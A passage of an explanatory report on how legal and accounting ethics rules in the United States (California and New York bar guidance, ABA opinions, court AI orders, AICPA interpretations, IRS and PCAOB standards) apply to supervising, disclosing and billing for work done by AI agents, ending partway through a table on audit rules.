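COPRAC's 2026 guidance is stricter than the ABA's opinion, at least on its face. It makes lawyers responsible for "reviewing and approving all outputs, decisions, advice, and filings". In the lease example, a California lawyer would have to review all 400 summaries. It is less clear whether the lawyer must also open all 400 leases, because the guidance elsewhere calls for lawyers to verify output with the learning and skill "reasonably necessary" for the matter. A lawyer who reads "no termination clause" in a summary cannot tell from the summary alone whether the tool missed one.

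The guidance divides competence into two duties. Before using a system, the lawyer must understand its capabilities, data sources, limits and main risks. For an agent, this includes knowing how much it can do by itself, when it may act without a prompt, which data it can reach and what safeguards exist. While using the system, the lawyer must exercise independent judgement by reviewing, verifying and correcting its output. The lawyer must also reassess the system periodically, because vendors update their models, and before using it for a new kind of task.

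Lawyers have to supervise an agent more closely as its autonomy increases. COPRAC is concerned that an agent may decide the order of the legal steps and which issues matter most, and so make strategic choices before any lawyer considers them. Errors can also build on one another. If an agent misreads a contract date, it may research the wrong limitation period and then draft a well-written argument around it. COPRAC says lawyers must not let an agent make substantive legal determinations, give legal advice, prepare and file pleadings or otherwise represent someone "without meaningful lawyer supervision" and review.

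A lawyer must evaluate and limit the access of any agent that can read firm email, message systems and client files. The lawyer must also prevent it from sending client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. The lawyer can set most of these controls before the agent starts, and they do more than proofreading the next morning to prevent the agent from sending an unreviewed letter overnight.

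Managers should set policies for agents, train lawyers and staff on the pitfalls of tools that run with little human direction, and update the policies and training as the systems change. COPRAC bases this on Rules 5.1 to 5.3, so California has firm-wide duties in addition to each lawyer's duty of competence.

### California's proposed rule comments

The guidance does not bind lawyers as the Rules of Professional Conduct do. On 22 August 2025 the Supreme Court of California directed the State Bar to consider moving the guidance's principles into the official comments on those rules, and to consider adding guidance on agents. COPRAC's working group watched live demonstrations of agents during its review, according to a staff report to the bar's trustees, *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026). The committee chose to amend only the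 comments, which guide how the rules are interpreted without changing their text. It accepted that further regulation might be needed if AI raised problems that existing rules do not adequately address.

COPRAC approved its first draft on 13 March 2026. The draft comment to Rule 1.1, set out in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), required a lawyer to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output". After public comments, COPRAC replaced that sentence on 12 June. The version that the State Bar then published requires a lawyer to exercise professional judgement over "all aspects" of using the technology, including inputs and outputs.

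Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) described the revision as broadening the competence requirements. The duty would cover more, since a lawyer would have to consider which files the agent receives and how it uses them, as well as what it produces. But the revision is less specific about what the lawyer must do. The March draft required verification of any output, while the June draft expressly requires it only for legal authorities the lawyer cites to a court, a client or another party.

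If an agent's chronology of a client's medical treatment gives the wrong date for an operation, a lawyer who used it without checking it would have failed the March test. Under the June draft, the lawyer could argue that checking only the dates that mattered to the claim was sound judgement. The June draft is more workable for a 3,000-page medical file, but it also makes it easier for a careless lawyer to call a quick skim "professional judgement".

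COPRAC left its proposals on Rules 5.1 and 5.3 unchanged between March and June. The Rule 5.1 proposal would add AI to the subjects on which managers must make reasonable efforts to have policies. The Rule 5.3 proposal would direct lawyers to instruct and supervise nonlawyer assistants in their use of technology, including AI. Both proposals are about people who use AI, and neither sets out how to supervise the AI itself.

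The wording is not final. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists the proposed AI amendments as open for comment until 12 January 2027. The proposals must then go to the bar's trustees, and the Supreme Court of California would have to approve any rule changes.

### Checking the result or checking every step

The main objection to California's approach is that it does not tell lawyers which parts of an agent's work to check. *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* (Stephens, 2026) describes an agent told to find the gaps in an opponent's brief, research counterarguments and draft a response. The agent searches, corrects itself and makes many decisions that the lawyer never sees. A lawyer who checks only the finished response may miss mistakes in those decisions, but retracing every step would mean redoing the research, which leaves no reason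 to use the agent.

Stephens works for Steno, a company that sells services and technology to lawyers, so he has an interest in rules that make agents cheap to use. He also criticized the March wording in July, after COPRAC had replaced it. But his objection still applies to the June draft and may be stronger against it, because "all aspects", read literally, could include every step the agent took.

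He thinks a likely solution is an exception for agents that would require lawyers only to verify the final output thoroughly. This would be simple to follow, but it would excuse lawyers from looking for the hidden errors he describes. He also warns that if California's rules are too strict, national firms may apply them everywhere, or lawyers may ignore them and use agents anyway.

Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, offers a middle course. Morris, a Los Angeles lawyer writing in a personal capacity, rejects both "verify every word" and "review only the final output". He would limit the duty to the "material aspects" of using the technology and adjust the amount of review to:

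- the importance of the task;
- how much the system can do and access by itself;
- whether a lawyer can trace its information to reliable sources;
- whether anyone outside the firm will receive the result or act on it;
- the likely consequences of an error.

He also says a workable standard should consider whether an action can be reversed. Formatting a document would need little review, while advice to a client would need much more.

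This is close to the ABA's approach, with factors that fit agents better. Its weak point is the word "material", because a lawyer cannot judge whether a step was material without knowing that it happened. Morris recognises that accurate text can still rest on a missing record or incomplete sources. He wants lawyers to be able to trace important facts and legal points, without requiring firms to save every prompt or reconstruct every computation. Firms would still need some record of what the agent searched for, opened and rejected.

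The choice between checking everything and checking only the end becomes less stark once the errors are separated by how a lawyer could find them. In the overnight motion:

- **An invented case** is visible in the final draft to anyone who looks it up. This takes minutes and does not require redoing the research.
- **A wrong fact** is detectable by comparing the draft with the client's file, which is quick if the agent linked each fact to a page.
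- **A damaging case that the agent found and dropped** leaves no trace in the draft, but a log of the agent's searches could reveal it.
- **A case the agent never found** appears in neither the draft nor the log. To find it, a lawyer has to run an independent search.

Only the last check repeats much of the agent's work, and the lawyer can limit it to the points on which the motion depends. Stephens is right that retracing every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent, but most useful checks do not require that, as long as the agent supplies sources and a readable log.

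The dropped case also raises a problem under the duty of candour. Model Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if they know of it and the other side has not cited it. An associate who finds such a case knows of it and has to deal with it, but if an agent finds and discards it, probably no lawyer has the actual knowledge the rule requires. A firm that keeps no log, or never reads it, could therefore avoid a disclosure it would have owed if a person had done the research. Supervision under Rule 1.1 or 5.3 would have to prevent this.

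A review at the end comes too late to stop actions the agent has already taken. Morris proposes that a lawyer approve important external communications, filings, advice and other consequential actions before they happen. The Oregon State Bar gives similar advice about chatbots that act by themselves. The Florida proposal that Robert reported goes further and would keep agents out of depositions and negotiations. Approval works well if the agent stops for it only a few times, at points that matter. If the agent asks for permission 60 times a night, the lawyer may start clicking "approve" without reading.

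Stephens also asks who the supervising lawyer is when an agent runs overnight, and worries that the partner might be strictly liable for everything it does. Existing rules settle much of this. The associate who started the agent must use it competently, the partner must make reasonable efforts to supervise the associate, and the firm's managers must make reasonable efforts to have suitable policies. None of these duties makes a lawyer automatically liable for every error.

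Morris would divide the work further by letting individual lawyers reasonably rely on tools and controls that the firm has approved, unless they see warning signs. Managers would remain responsible for investigating vendors, setting up the systems, limiting access, training staff and monitoring results. Relying on the firm's approval makes sense for data security, which an associate has no practical way to audit. It is riskier for the quality of legal work, because managers may approve an agent assuming that associates will check its citations, while associates assume that an approved agent does not invent them.

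## When must clients and courts be told?

A firm can supervise an AI agent closely without telling its client or the court that an agent did the work. Whether the firm must tell them depends on rules that ethics committees first developed for work done by people. Law firms gave work to temporary lawyers and outside companies, often without the client's knowledge, decades before they had AI.

### Temporary lawyers and outsourcing companies

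In Formal Opinion 88-356 (1988), the ABA concluded that a firm ordinarily need not tell a client that a temporary lawyer, hired for one project or a limited period, is working on the case. Clients who hire a firm accept that its staff will do the work and see the file. According to the law firm McGuireWoods's summary, the ABA made an exception for temporary lawyers who work independently, without close supervision by one of the firm's own lawyers. In that case, the firm must tell the client and obtain consent.

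Twenty years later, the American Bar Association's *ABA Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008) explained that this assumed the firm had so much control over the temporary lawyer that the person was "tantamount to an employee", whom it could discipline or fire.

Some authorities rejected the ABA's test and wanted lawyers to disclose every use of a temporary lawyer and get the client's consent, however close the supervision. The D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 284*, adopted in 1998, lists the Supreme Court of Kentucky and bar associations in Illinois, New York and Ohio among them. The Kentucky court reasoned that the client should be able "to make an intelligent decision" about the arrangement. The Illinois State Bar Association later moved towards the ABA's position, and its Opinion 98-02 does not require lawyers to disclose the use of a temporary lawyer who is paid by the hour and works under close supervision.

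The D.C. Bar itself took a middle position. A lawyer must tell the client about a temporary lawyer and obtain consent if the arrangement seems "reasonably likely to be material to the representation", or likely to affect the client's reasonable expectations. A client might care, for example, that the temporary lawyer will leave halfway through a long case, or has recently worked for a firm that represents the client's opponents. If the client chose the firm for its partners' expertise, they should also be told when someone else will do important work without those partners' close supervision. But the firm need not mention a temporary lawyer who writes a single research memo, or one whose work takes little judgement, such as summarising deposition transcripts.

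Outsourcing raised a second problem, confidentiality. When a firm sends documents to an outside company, the people who read them work for that company, and the firm usually cannot discipline or dismiss them. The ABA therefore concluded in 2008 that clients do not implicitly agree to let such outsiders see confidential information when they hire a firm, so the firm needs their informed consent first. Careful review of the finished work would not remove that need, because the outsiders would already have seen the file.

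Under the ABA's opinions, a firm could stay silent if it supervised the work closely and kept the client's secrets inside the firm. Where the D.C. Bar's test applied, the firm also had to consider whether the client would care.

None of these opinions mentions AI, and the D.C. Bar expressly limited its opinion to lawyers, but they are still fairly good analogies for the overnight motion. The agent chose the authorities while the associate was at home, and nobody opened the cases afterwards. That is hard to call close supervision, so the ABA's 1988 reasoning suggests the client should be told. If the agent ran on a vendor's computers, the confidential file also left the firm, as it does in outsourcing.

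### When the ABA expects lawyers to tell clients about AI

In Formal Opinion 512, the ABA did not adopt a general duty to tell clients about generative AI. Whether a lawyer must do so depends on the facts, but the committee identified several situations in which the answer is yes:

- The client asks how the lawyer did the work, or whether the lawyer used AI.
- The engagement agreement, or the client's own guidelines for its outside lawyers, requires disclosure.
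- The lawyer wants to put information about the case into a self-learning tool, which could later reveal it to other people. This requires informed consent, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.
- The use of AI affects the basis for the fee or whether the fee is reasonable.
- The output will influence a significant decision in the case, such as when a lawyer relies on AI to predict the outcome of a trial or to help select a jury.

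The ABA's explanation for the last of these, which is close to its reasoning in 1988, is that a client would reasonably want to know whether the lawyer is exercising independent judgement or deferring to the tool. The committee also warned that secret use of AI could breach the expectations of a client who chose the lawyer for a particular skill. It told lawyers to weigh, among other factors, how much knowing about the AI would change the client's confidence in the work.

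This leaves much AI use undisclosed. Suppose a lawyer uses a secure AI tool, which is not trained on its users' documents, to draft a routine lease. The lawyer checks every clause against the client's instructions and bills for the actual time spent. If the client has not asked about AI and the engagement letter does not mention it, the lawyer probably has no duty to disclose its use. This is defensible because a licensed professional has checked the work and the client's information is safe.

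It is less clear whether the agent's work on the overnight motion must be disclosed. A motion to dismiss can end a case, so the choice of arguments looks like a significant decision, and the agent largely made that choice. But the duty to disclose depends on the lawyer recognising this. A partner who found the draft persuasive may sincerely believe that they exercised independent judgement by reading it. The associate knows more about how the draft was produced, but may never speak to the client.

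The first two situations on the ABA's list also depend on the client acting first. A large company with its own legal department can write AI terms into its guidelines for outside lawyers. Someone who hires a lawyer once, for a divorce or an eviction, may not know to ask, so the clients least able to judge the work are also the least likely to learn how the lawyer produced it.

### What California and New York add

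The State Bar of California's 2026 guidance goes somewhat further. A lawyer "must consider disclosure" of plans to use AI, including how the lawyer will use it and its benefits and risks. The lawyer must also reassess what to tell the client as the case proceeds, considering the technology and the client's sophistication. If the client gives instructions restricting AI, the lawyer must follow them.

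A duty to consider disclosure is weak on its own, because a lawyer can satisfy it by thinking the matter over and deciding to stay silent. But the same passage also gives lawyers a firmer duty to make sure the client knows whose legal advice they are getting and how the important decisions in the case are made. If an agent decides which arguments lead a motion and a lawyer only approves them, the client probably can't know these things without being told about the agent.

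Under California's test, lawyers need informed consent before entering a client's confidential information into any generative AI system that may present material risks to confidentiality or security. This could include a tool that never trains on client files, if its security is poor.

The New York State Bar Association's guidelines cover client communication, disclosure and consent in guideline 4A, and fees and expenses in guideline 5A.

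### What the bill reveals

A client who isn't told about AI during a case may still notice it in the bill. The ABA's guidance on billing, too, began with human labour. Under Formal Opinion 00-420 (2000), a firm that bills a contract lawyer's work as legal fees can add a surcharge without telling the client, as long as the total is reasonable. According to Spahn, a lawyer at McGuireWoods who summarises ethics opinions, the client can then reasonably expect that the firm has supervised the contract lawyer. If the firm instead bills the work as an expense, it may charge only what it paid plus a reasonable share of its overhead, unless the client agrees to more.

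For example, a firm might pay a contract lawyer $60 an hour and bill the client $200 an hour in legal fees. It need not reveal the $140 difference. The D.C. Bar reasoned that firms do not tell clients what they pay their permanent associates either. But Spahn notes that some states require lawyers to disclose both the hiring and the surcharge.

AI changes the calculation because most of the labour no longer consists of anyone's hours. Suppose a lawyer who charges $400 an hour used to spend six hours drafting a certain kind of motion, for a fee of $2,400. Now the lawyer spends 15 minutes instructing an agent and 45 minutes reviewing the draft. The agent runs for three hours, and the vendor charges $30 for this use. The lawyer also spent two hours learning the system. Under the ABA and California guidance, an hourly bill would look like this:

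| Item | Time or cost | What the client pays |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing the agent | 15 minutes | $100 |
| Reviewing and correcting the draft | 45 minutes | $300 |
| Lawyer's time saved | 5 hours | Nothing |
| Agent's running time | 3 hours | Nothing |
| Learning to use the system | 2 hours | Normally nothing |
| The firm's general AI subscription | Monthly fee | Nothing extra, because it is overhead |
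| Vendor's charge for this motion | $30 | $30, if the fee agreement allows it |

The bill comes to $430. The entry for the agent's running time is an inference, because the guidance covers only the time lawyers spend. The New York State Bar Association has likewise told lawyers not to bill for time saved by AI or time spent learning a new tool, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. The ABA allows an exception for learning time when the client asks for a particular tool and agrees to pay for the lawyer to learn it.

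These rules are stricter than those for contract lawyers. A firm can charge a client more than it pays a contract lawyer, but it cannot bill an agent's three hours at an associate's rate. In California, it also cannot mark up the vendor's $30 charge without the client's informed written consent. So under hourly billing, most of the saving goes to the client unless the firm negotiates a higher rate.

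That gives a firm a reason to exaggerate its hours. If the lawyer in the example recorded six hours, the client would see a familiar figure and have no reason to object. That entry would be false even if the lawyer had no duty to mention AI. An honest entry of one hour may lead a client who remembers paying for six to ask what changed, and under Opinion 512 the lawyer must then answer. But a client who has never bought such a motion would learn little from the entry.

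A flat-fee bill doesn't show the client any hours. If the lawyer charges $2,400 for the motion before and after adopting the agent, the bills are identical, although the lawyer's earnings have risen from $400 to $2,400 per hour of work. The ABA said in Opinion 512 that it may be unreasonable to keep charging the same flat fee when AI makes the work much faster. The State Bar of California suggests that lawyers consider flat fees for predictable assignments and build the savings into competitive prices. It wants fee agreements to explain how much AI affects the lawyer's rates, whatever the billing method.

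A lawyer could object that the client agreed to pay $2,400 for a good motion and received one. Time is only one factor in whether a fee is reasonable; skill, results and customary prices count too. The lawyer also bears the loss if the agent produces a poor draft and the job takes ten hours. This argument is fair if the client knew roughly what they were buying and could compare prices, but much weaker if the client agreed because the lawyer let them believe the motion would take most of a day.

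Billing also affects how much checking gets done. If opening every cited case takes two more hours, a lawyer who bills by the hour can charge another $800, while one on a flat fee earns nothing extra. Flat fees protect the client from padded hours, but they also give the lawyer a reason to skim the work and sign it. A client who agrees to a flat fee could reduce that risk by asking the firm to specify what a lawyer will verify.

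### What judges want to know

A court mainly needs the facts and authorities in a filing to be genuine. Judges disagree about whether knowing that a lawyer used AI helps them ensure this.

In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court for the Northern District of Texas issued the first standing order on AI in court filings. Hundreds of state and federal judges have since issued or amended orders, rules and guidance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025).

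Disclosure rules differ between two federal judges in Manhattan. Judge John P. Cronan requires any attorney who signs a filing prepared with an AI tool to attach a signed certification. He also holds all litigants responsible for verifying the tool's output. Judge Vernon S. Broderick also requires a certification, unless the lawyer used generative AI only for research. A lawyer who omits a required certification may face sanctions, which the law firm Ropes & Gray says can include striking the document.

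Judge Broderick's exemption for research spares lawyers from reporting every search, but many invented citations would enter filings through research. A lawyer could ask a chatbot for supporting cases, write the brief by hand around its answers and have nothing to certify, while a lawyer who found every case personally but used AI to shorten a paragraph might have to certify.

### New York's rule: verify, but no general duty to disclose

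The New York State Unified Court System rejected a general disclosure requirement. Its *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added Part 161 to the court rules, effective 1 June. Under Part 161, lawyers may use AI to prepare court papers and "should not be required" to disclose that use when they submit them. The stated reason is that lawyers have the same duties for every submission, whether or not they used AI.

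Part 161 also contains a model rule that individual courts may adopt. Under this rule, anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must review it carefully and check for themselves that none of its cases, statutes or other content is invented. By signing, the lawyer certifies both that this review took place and that the paper contains nothing invented. If the partner in the overnight example filed the motion in a court with this rule, the certification would be false even if every case were real, because no one had independently checked.

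The model rule is narrower than California's SB 574, which requires a responsible attorney to personally verify each citation. The model rule's certification covers fabricated material, so citing a real case that does not support the argument would not make the certification false. The lawyer could still breach other duties by misdescribing the case.

Even with Part 161, individual New York judges may adopt the model rule, set their own AI requirements or add nothing, as the New York State Unified Court System (2026) explained in a notice to lawyers. A litigator in the state therefore has to check the judge's rules at the start of each case.

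On 26 October 2026 the court system's AI advisory committee followed this with a guide for attorneys. According to the Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026), lawyers need not disclose AI use but must verify every citation and document the checking. *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」*, a news report from Taiwan by 何 (2026), says lawyers should check AI output in established databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, look for hidden bias or inappropriate wording, and keep a written record of these checks.

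Connecticut's judges have also concentrated on verification, requiring in June 2026 that lawyers and people representing themselves independently check all citations, legal authorities and evidence produced by generative AI. Those who do not comply risk sanctions that could end their case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

California's SB 574 will require both verification and disclosure to the court. New York's legislators have considered a similar bill, Senate Bill S2698, which Mondaq's *New York's Part 161* describes as pending in committee. It would require lawyers to disclose that they used generative AI to draft a filing. According to Fox Rothschild's *AI in New York Litigation*, the lawyer would submit an affidavit (a sworn written statement) certifying that a human reviewed the source material and verified the AI-generated content.

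### Does telling the court help?

New York's advisory committee argued that the certification already implicit in a lawyer's signature is better protection against invented cases than a disclosure requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026). One attraction of this approach is that it focuses on whether the filing is accurate, which a notice about AI does not guarantee.

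Disclosure also becomes less informative as AI spreads. Part 161 defines AI broadly enough to cover many systems that make predictions or recommendations, and the State Bar of California points out that ordinary research and document-review platforms already include such systems. If lawyers had to report all of them, most filings would carry a notice, and a judge couldn't tell from it whether AI had corrected a brief's grammar or an agent had researched and written the brief. Narrower definitions avoid this problem, but lawyers then have to work out which features of their software count.

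However, the committee's argument has a serious weakness, because lawyers were already certifying their papers by signing them when the first invented cases reached the courts. Reminding lawyers what a signature means may help those who had not realised that AI invents cases, but it helps less when a partner signs in good faith because a trusted associate prepared the draft.

Disclosure could help that partner more than it helps the judge. Before stating whether AI contributed to a motion, the partner has to ask the associate. In the overnight example, that question would probably have revealed the agent, and the partner would have known to check whether the cases existed. But the partner learns nothing if a secretary attaches the same certificate to every filing and the partner never asks.

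Another advantage of a sworn statement like the one in S2698 is that it identifies the check as well as the tool. A judge can't learn from "AI assisted with this brief" whether anyone opened the cases. If a named lawyer swears to having read each cited authority, the court has a specific claim to test. Such a requirement would be useful even for briefs written entirely by people, which weakens the case for attaching it only to AI.

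Lawyers who oppose disclosure may also worry that a judge will trust an AI-assisted brief less even when it is accurate. A later section discusses experiments on how people react to such disclosures. If disclosure greatly reduces trust, lawyers will have a reason to interpret "use of AI" as narrowly as they can.

New York lawyers may still have to disclose AI use after a problem appears. Mondaq's *The More Things Change the More They Stay the Same* notes that the model rule, then still a proposal, would not stop a judge from asking later whether a lawyer used AI, especially if a filing seems to contain invented material. By then, the other side may have spent hours looking for cases that do not exist. The written record that the October guide recommends would at least let the lawyer show who checked each citation and how, but Part 161 does not require one.

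## What do accounting and auditing standards require?

Auditors of companies listed in the United States must keep a record of who checked their work, which New York's courts only recommend for lawyers' filings. American accountants must also tell clients before giving confidential information to an outside provider, under a rule that predates generative AI. Either requirement could reveal hidden AI work, but both were written for staff and outside firms, and it is not obvious how far they cover an AI agent.

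### How offshoring led to a duty to tell clients

In the early 2000s, some US accounting firms began sending clients' tax documents to preparers in India, who completed the returns for the US firms to review and sign. In March 2004, Miller and Anderson, the AICPA's general counsel and a senior vice-president, wrote in answer to accountants' questions that the AICPA's Code of Professional Conduct did not require members to tell clients about outside providers, and that disclosure was "at the sole discretion of the practitioner". They added that the accountant would still be responsible for a leak at the provider, even after taking every recommended precaution.

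According to a short notice, *AICPA considers additional outsourcing guidance*, the AICPA relied on the nearest existing rule, a ruling called "Computer Processing of Client Returns". It told members to take "all necessary precautions" when they used an outside service. In October 2004 the AICPA's ethics committee adopted stricter rulings, effective from July 2005, that did call for members to tell clients about outsourcing.

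Those rulings survive as three interpretations in the Code, which the AICPA (2026) has updated through July:

- **1.150.040:** Before disclosing confidential client information to a third-party service provider, the accountant should tell the client, preferably in writing, that the firm may use one. If the client objects, the accountant should either do the work without the provider or decline it.
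- **1.300.040:** The accountant should make sure that the provider has the necessary qualifications, skills and resources. The accountant must then plan and supervise the provider's work and obtain enough data to support the result.
- **1.700.040:** Before disclosing the information, the accountant should either sign a confidentiality contract with the provider and get reasonable assurance about its safeguards, or obtain the client's specific consent.

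An accountant who departs from an interpretation has to justify doing so in any disciplinary hearing. State licensing laws often incorporate AICPA standards, which makes the standards legally binding on accountants who aren't AICPA members too.

Accountants' duty to tell clients about outside providers is weaker than it looks. The ABA's 2008 opinion on outsourcing requires lawyers to get informed consent before confidential files leave the firm, but an accountant with a suitable contract can go ahead unless the client objects. The accountant only has to say that the firm "may" use a provider. A client could read that in an engagement letter without learning that the provider is an AI company or that its agent will prepare the return.

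The duty also applies only when confidential information goes to someone outside the firm. A firm that builds its own agent and runs it on its own computers has no third-party provider to disclose, so this interpretation would not require it to tell the client anything. Running the agent in-house keeps the client's information safer, but the client still doesn't know who did the work.

The advice on vetting providers is also dated. The AICPA suggests asking banks and other accountants for references and looking at articles and books the provider has written, which helps when the provider is a freelance bookkeeper. For an AI agent, the last suggestion on the AICPA's list, the accountant's own evaluation, is much more useful because the firm can run the agent on last year's returns and compare the results.

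### Hosted software or a service provider?

Under 1.150.040, an accountant does not have to tell the client about a provider of "administrative support services". The AICPA's examples are record storage, software application hosting and the authorised electronic transmission of tax returns. Many AI agents run as hosted software, so this exemption could remove the duty to tell clients about them.

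Suppose a bakery owner uploads a year of receipts and bank statements to her accountant's website. An AI agent run by an outside company sorts the spending into business and personal, decides how to deduct the cost of a new oven, completes the return and drafts two questions for the owner. The accountant reads the return and signs it.

One can reasonably argue that an AI agent is hosted software. Accountants have used outside companies' tax programs for decades without telling each client, and those programs also turn a client's figures into a finished return. The AICPA's tax standards support this argument. *Tax ethics and use of generative AI systems*, in The Tax Adviser, explains that the standards list artificial intelligence as a "tool", alongside tax preparation software and research publications, and leave the accountant responsible for the completed return. Requiring notice for every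 hosted program with an AI feature would also produce notices that nobody reads.

The opposing argument is based on what the agent does. Hosting means running a program on someone's servers, whatever the program is for. In all three of the AICPA's examples, the professional work is left to the accountant. A storage company, for instance, keeps the bakery's receipts but does not decide which are deductible. The Code's definition of a third-party service provider lists bookkeeping, tax return preparation and "related clerical and data entry functions" as examples of assistance. If a person in another company typed the bakery's receipts into the return, the accountant would have to tell the owner. It would be odd if the duty disappeared because an agent typed them and also chose the deductions.

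The tax standards give less support than they seem to for treating AI like other software. Classifying AI as a tool establishes who is responsible for the return, but not whether the client should know that an outside company has her bank statements. In 2025, The Tax Adviser gave as examples of tools research subscriptions and software that performs calculations and carries amounts to the right place on a return. Neither sorts a client's personal spending from her business spending.

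The second argument is stronger for the bakery's agent because it does the work that the Indian preparers did in 2004. A program that only adds up figures the accountant has entered still looks like hosted software. Many products will fall between the two, but a firm that is unsure can easily add a sentence to its engagement letter.

Even if the agent is hosted software, the exemption in 1.150.040 removes only the duty to tell the client. The hosting company is still a third-party service provider under that interpretation, and the other two interpretations contain no such exemption. A firm could argue that those two don't apply because hosting supports the firm and does not help it provide a professional service, but that argument is hard to make about an agent that prepares returns.

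### What the AICPA has said about AI

The AICPA has not settled the question. Its Code, as updated through July 2026, lists no new or pending interpretation about AI. Under 1.700.040, the AICPA links to a staff article, "AI through an ethics lens". The article has no official authority, but the link suggests that AICPA staff think AI raises questions about disclosing information to providers. The AICPA does not link to the article under 1.150.040, which contains the duty to tell clients and the hosting exemption.

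Other AICPA material concerns the quality of the work. AICPA's *TQA Section 400.02* (2026) addresses how members should judge whether a technology's output is appropriate for its purpose. XBRL International's *AICPA addresses ethics of AI in audits* reports that Danielle Supkis-Cheek of the audit software company Caseware, speaking at an AICPA webcast, compared using AI to using staff or experts, since an accountant has to review the work in either case. CertPro (2026) reports that the ethics committee's draft plan for 2027 to 2030 includes AI among the challenges to address, so a clearer rule may come.

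*Should I disclose my use of gen AI to clients?*, published in the Journal of Accountancy in April 2025, took the opposite view from the provider argument. Written by a consultant at CNA, whose group underwrites the AICPA's liability insurance programme, it concluded that no specific federal law or professional standard required CPAs to disclose their use of generative AI. That is true of rules that name AI, but 1.150.040 covers outside providers of any kind, so it can apply to an AI company without naming AI.

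The same column still recommended disclosure and consent. It warned that a client who suffers a loss and then discovers hidden AI use could accuse the accountant of incompetence or even fraud. An insurer benefits when accountants are cautious, but such a complaint is plausible.

### When sharing a tax return is a crime

Tax return preparers are also subject to a federal criminal law. Section 7216 of the Internal Revenue Code prohibits them from knowingly or recklessly disclosing a client's tax return information, or using it for anything except preparing the return, unless the client consents or an exception applies. The penalty is a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine rises to $100,000 for some violations connected with identity theft.

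Consent under section 7216 is much more demanding than the AICPA's notice. The client has to sign and date the consent before the disclosure, and it must identify who will receive the information and why. A general sentence in an engagement letter about possible outside providers would not be enough.

The main exception for AI companies covers "auxiliary services", which support the preparation of returns. A preparer can share information without the client's consent if the recipient is a US company that offers these services to preparers. In 2024, The Tax Adviser wrote that a firm's own AI system, or a specialist system hosted by another company, would probably qualify. It raised more concerns about general chatbots, including how anyone would protect taxpayer information that reached one improperly. A company that sells a chatbot to the general public does not obviously offer services to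 tax preparers, so an employee who pastes a client's wage statement into a personal chatbot account may be disclosing it illegally.

A preparer who uses a specialist agent may need consent to share information with it. The Treasury's regulations let a preparer share information with another preparer without consent only if the recipient does not make "substantive determinations" affecting the tax owed, which involve analysing, interpreting or applying the law. An agent makes no such determination when it copies the price of the bakery's oven from a receipt, but it seems to be applying the law when it decides how the owner may deduct the oven.

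A firm could reply that ordinary tax software also applies the law when it calculates what a client owes, and that the accountant makes the real determination by approving the return. This argument is strong if the agent offers two possible treatments of the oven and the accountant chooses one. It is much weaker if the accountant approves a finished return without knowing that there was a choice. The quality of the accountant's review could therefore affect whether the firm needed the client's consent.

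The regulations generally require consent before a US preparer sends return information abroad. This restriction became important with the offshoring of the 2000s. An accountant who uses a hosted agent may not know which country its servers are in and should ask before uploading anything.

### The IRS guidelines and the person who signs

The Office of Professional Responsibility, which enforces the conduct rules for people who practise before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), issued its first guidelines on generative AI on 24 June 2026. They apply the existing rules, known as Circular 230, to AI. The Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* quotes the office as calling AI "a powerful tool, not a substitute for professional judgment". The office also said that qualified professionals must make final decisions.

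Tax practitioners who use AI remain responsible for doing accurate work, keeping data confidential and charging reasonable fees, according to guidance from the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility. The office also recommends using AI as a support tool, not as a fully autonomous agent, and passing savings on to clients. This summary of the guidance comes from *IRS Office of Professional Responsibility issues guidelines on AI use in tax practice* by Thomson Reuters, which sells AI software for tax work. In *OPR Guidance on Use of AI in Tax Practice*, Stromsem (2026) calls the guidance "broad and general" and attributes this partly to changing technology.

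Circular 230 raises the same classification problem. The Tax Adviser explains that practitioners who rely on someone else's work can satisfy their duty of diligence if they took reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. Circular 230 has no similar provision for relying on tools. If an agent is a tool, the accountant cannot claim this protection and has to show that their own work was diligent.

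Tax firms often use three levels of review, and diligence involves different checks at each. In a mechanical review, someone checks the data entry and the software's calculations. In a technical review, someone looks for tax issues and missing information. The signing partner then considers whether the return looks right, given what they know about the client.

An agent could weaken this arrangement even if every level stays in the firm's manual. Suppose the bakery owner bought the oven for her home and uploaded the receipt by mistake, and the agent entered the oven as bakery equipment. A partner who knows the client would see nothing unusual about a bakery buying an oven and would sign the return under penalty of perjury. Only someone who opened the receipt would notice the home delivery address.

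The AICPA's tax standards let accountants rely in good faith on information from the client without verifying it, unless it appears wrong, incomplete or inconsistent. Here the client's receipt contained the warning, but the accountant saw only the agent's summary. Treating that summary as information from the client would stretch the standard. A firm can avoid the problem by having the agent link each figure to its source document and having a person open the documents for large or unusual figures.

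### What audit records would show

Audits have stricter record-keeping rules because investors who are not the auditor's clients rely on the results. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that perform them.

In a hypothetical audit, an agent compares a company's 20,000 sales invoices with its shipping records. It finds 60 mismatches, decides that 52 are harmless differences in timing, and reports the other eight to a junior auditor. The junior investigates them and signs the working paper, and a manager reviews it. The table shows how four of the board's rules would apply. The last two columns are inferences, because the board did not design the rules for agents.

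| Rule | What it requires | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS 1201, supervision | Supervisors instruct the audit team and review whether its work supports the conclusions | How 60 mismatches became eight, if the manager asks | The agent, if the manager assumes the junior compared the invoices |
| AS 1215, documentation | An experienced outsider can understand each procedure and see who performed and reviewed it, and when | That an agent made the comparison, and how | The 52 dismissed mismatches, if the file contains only the final eight |
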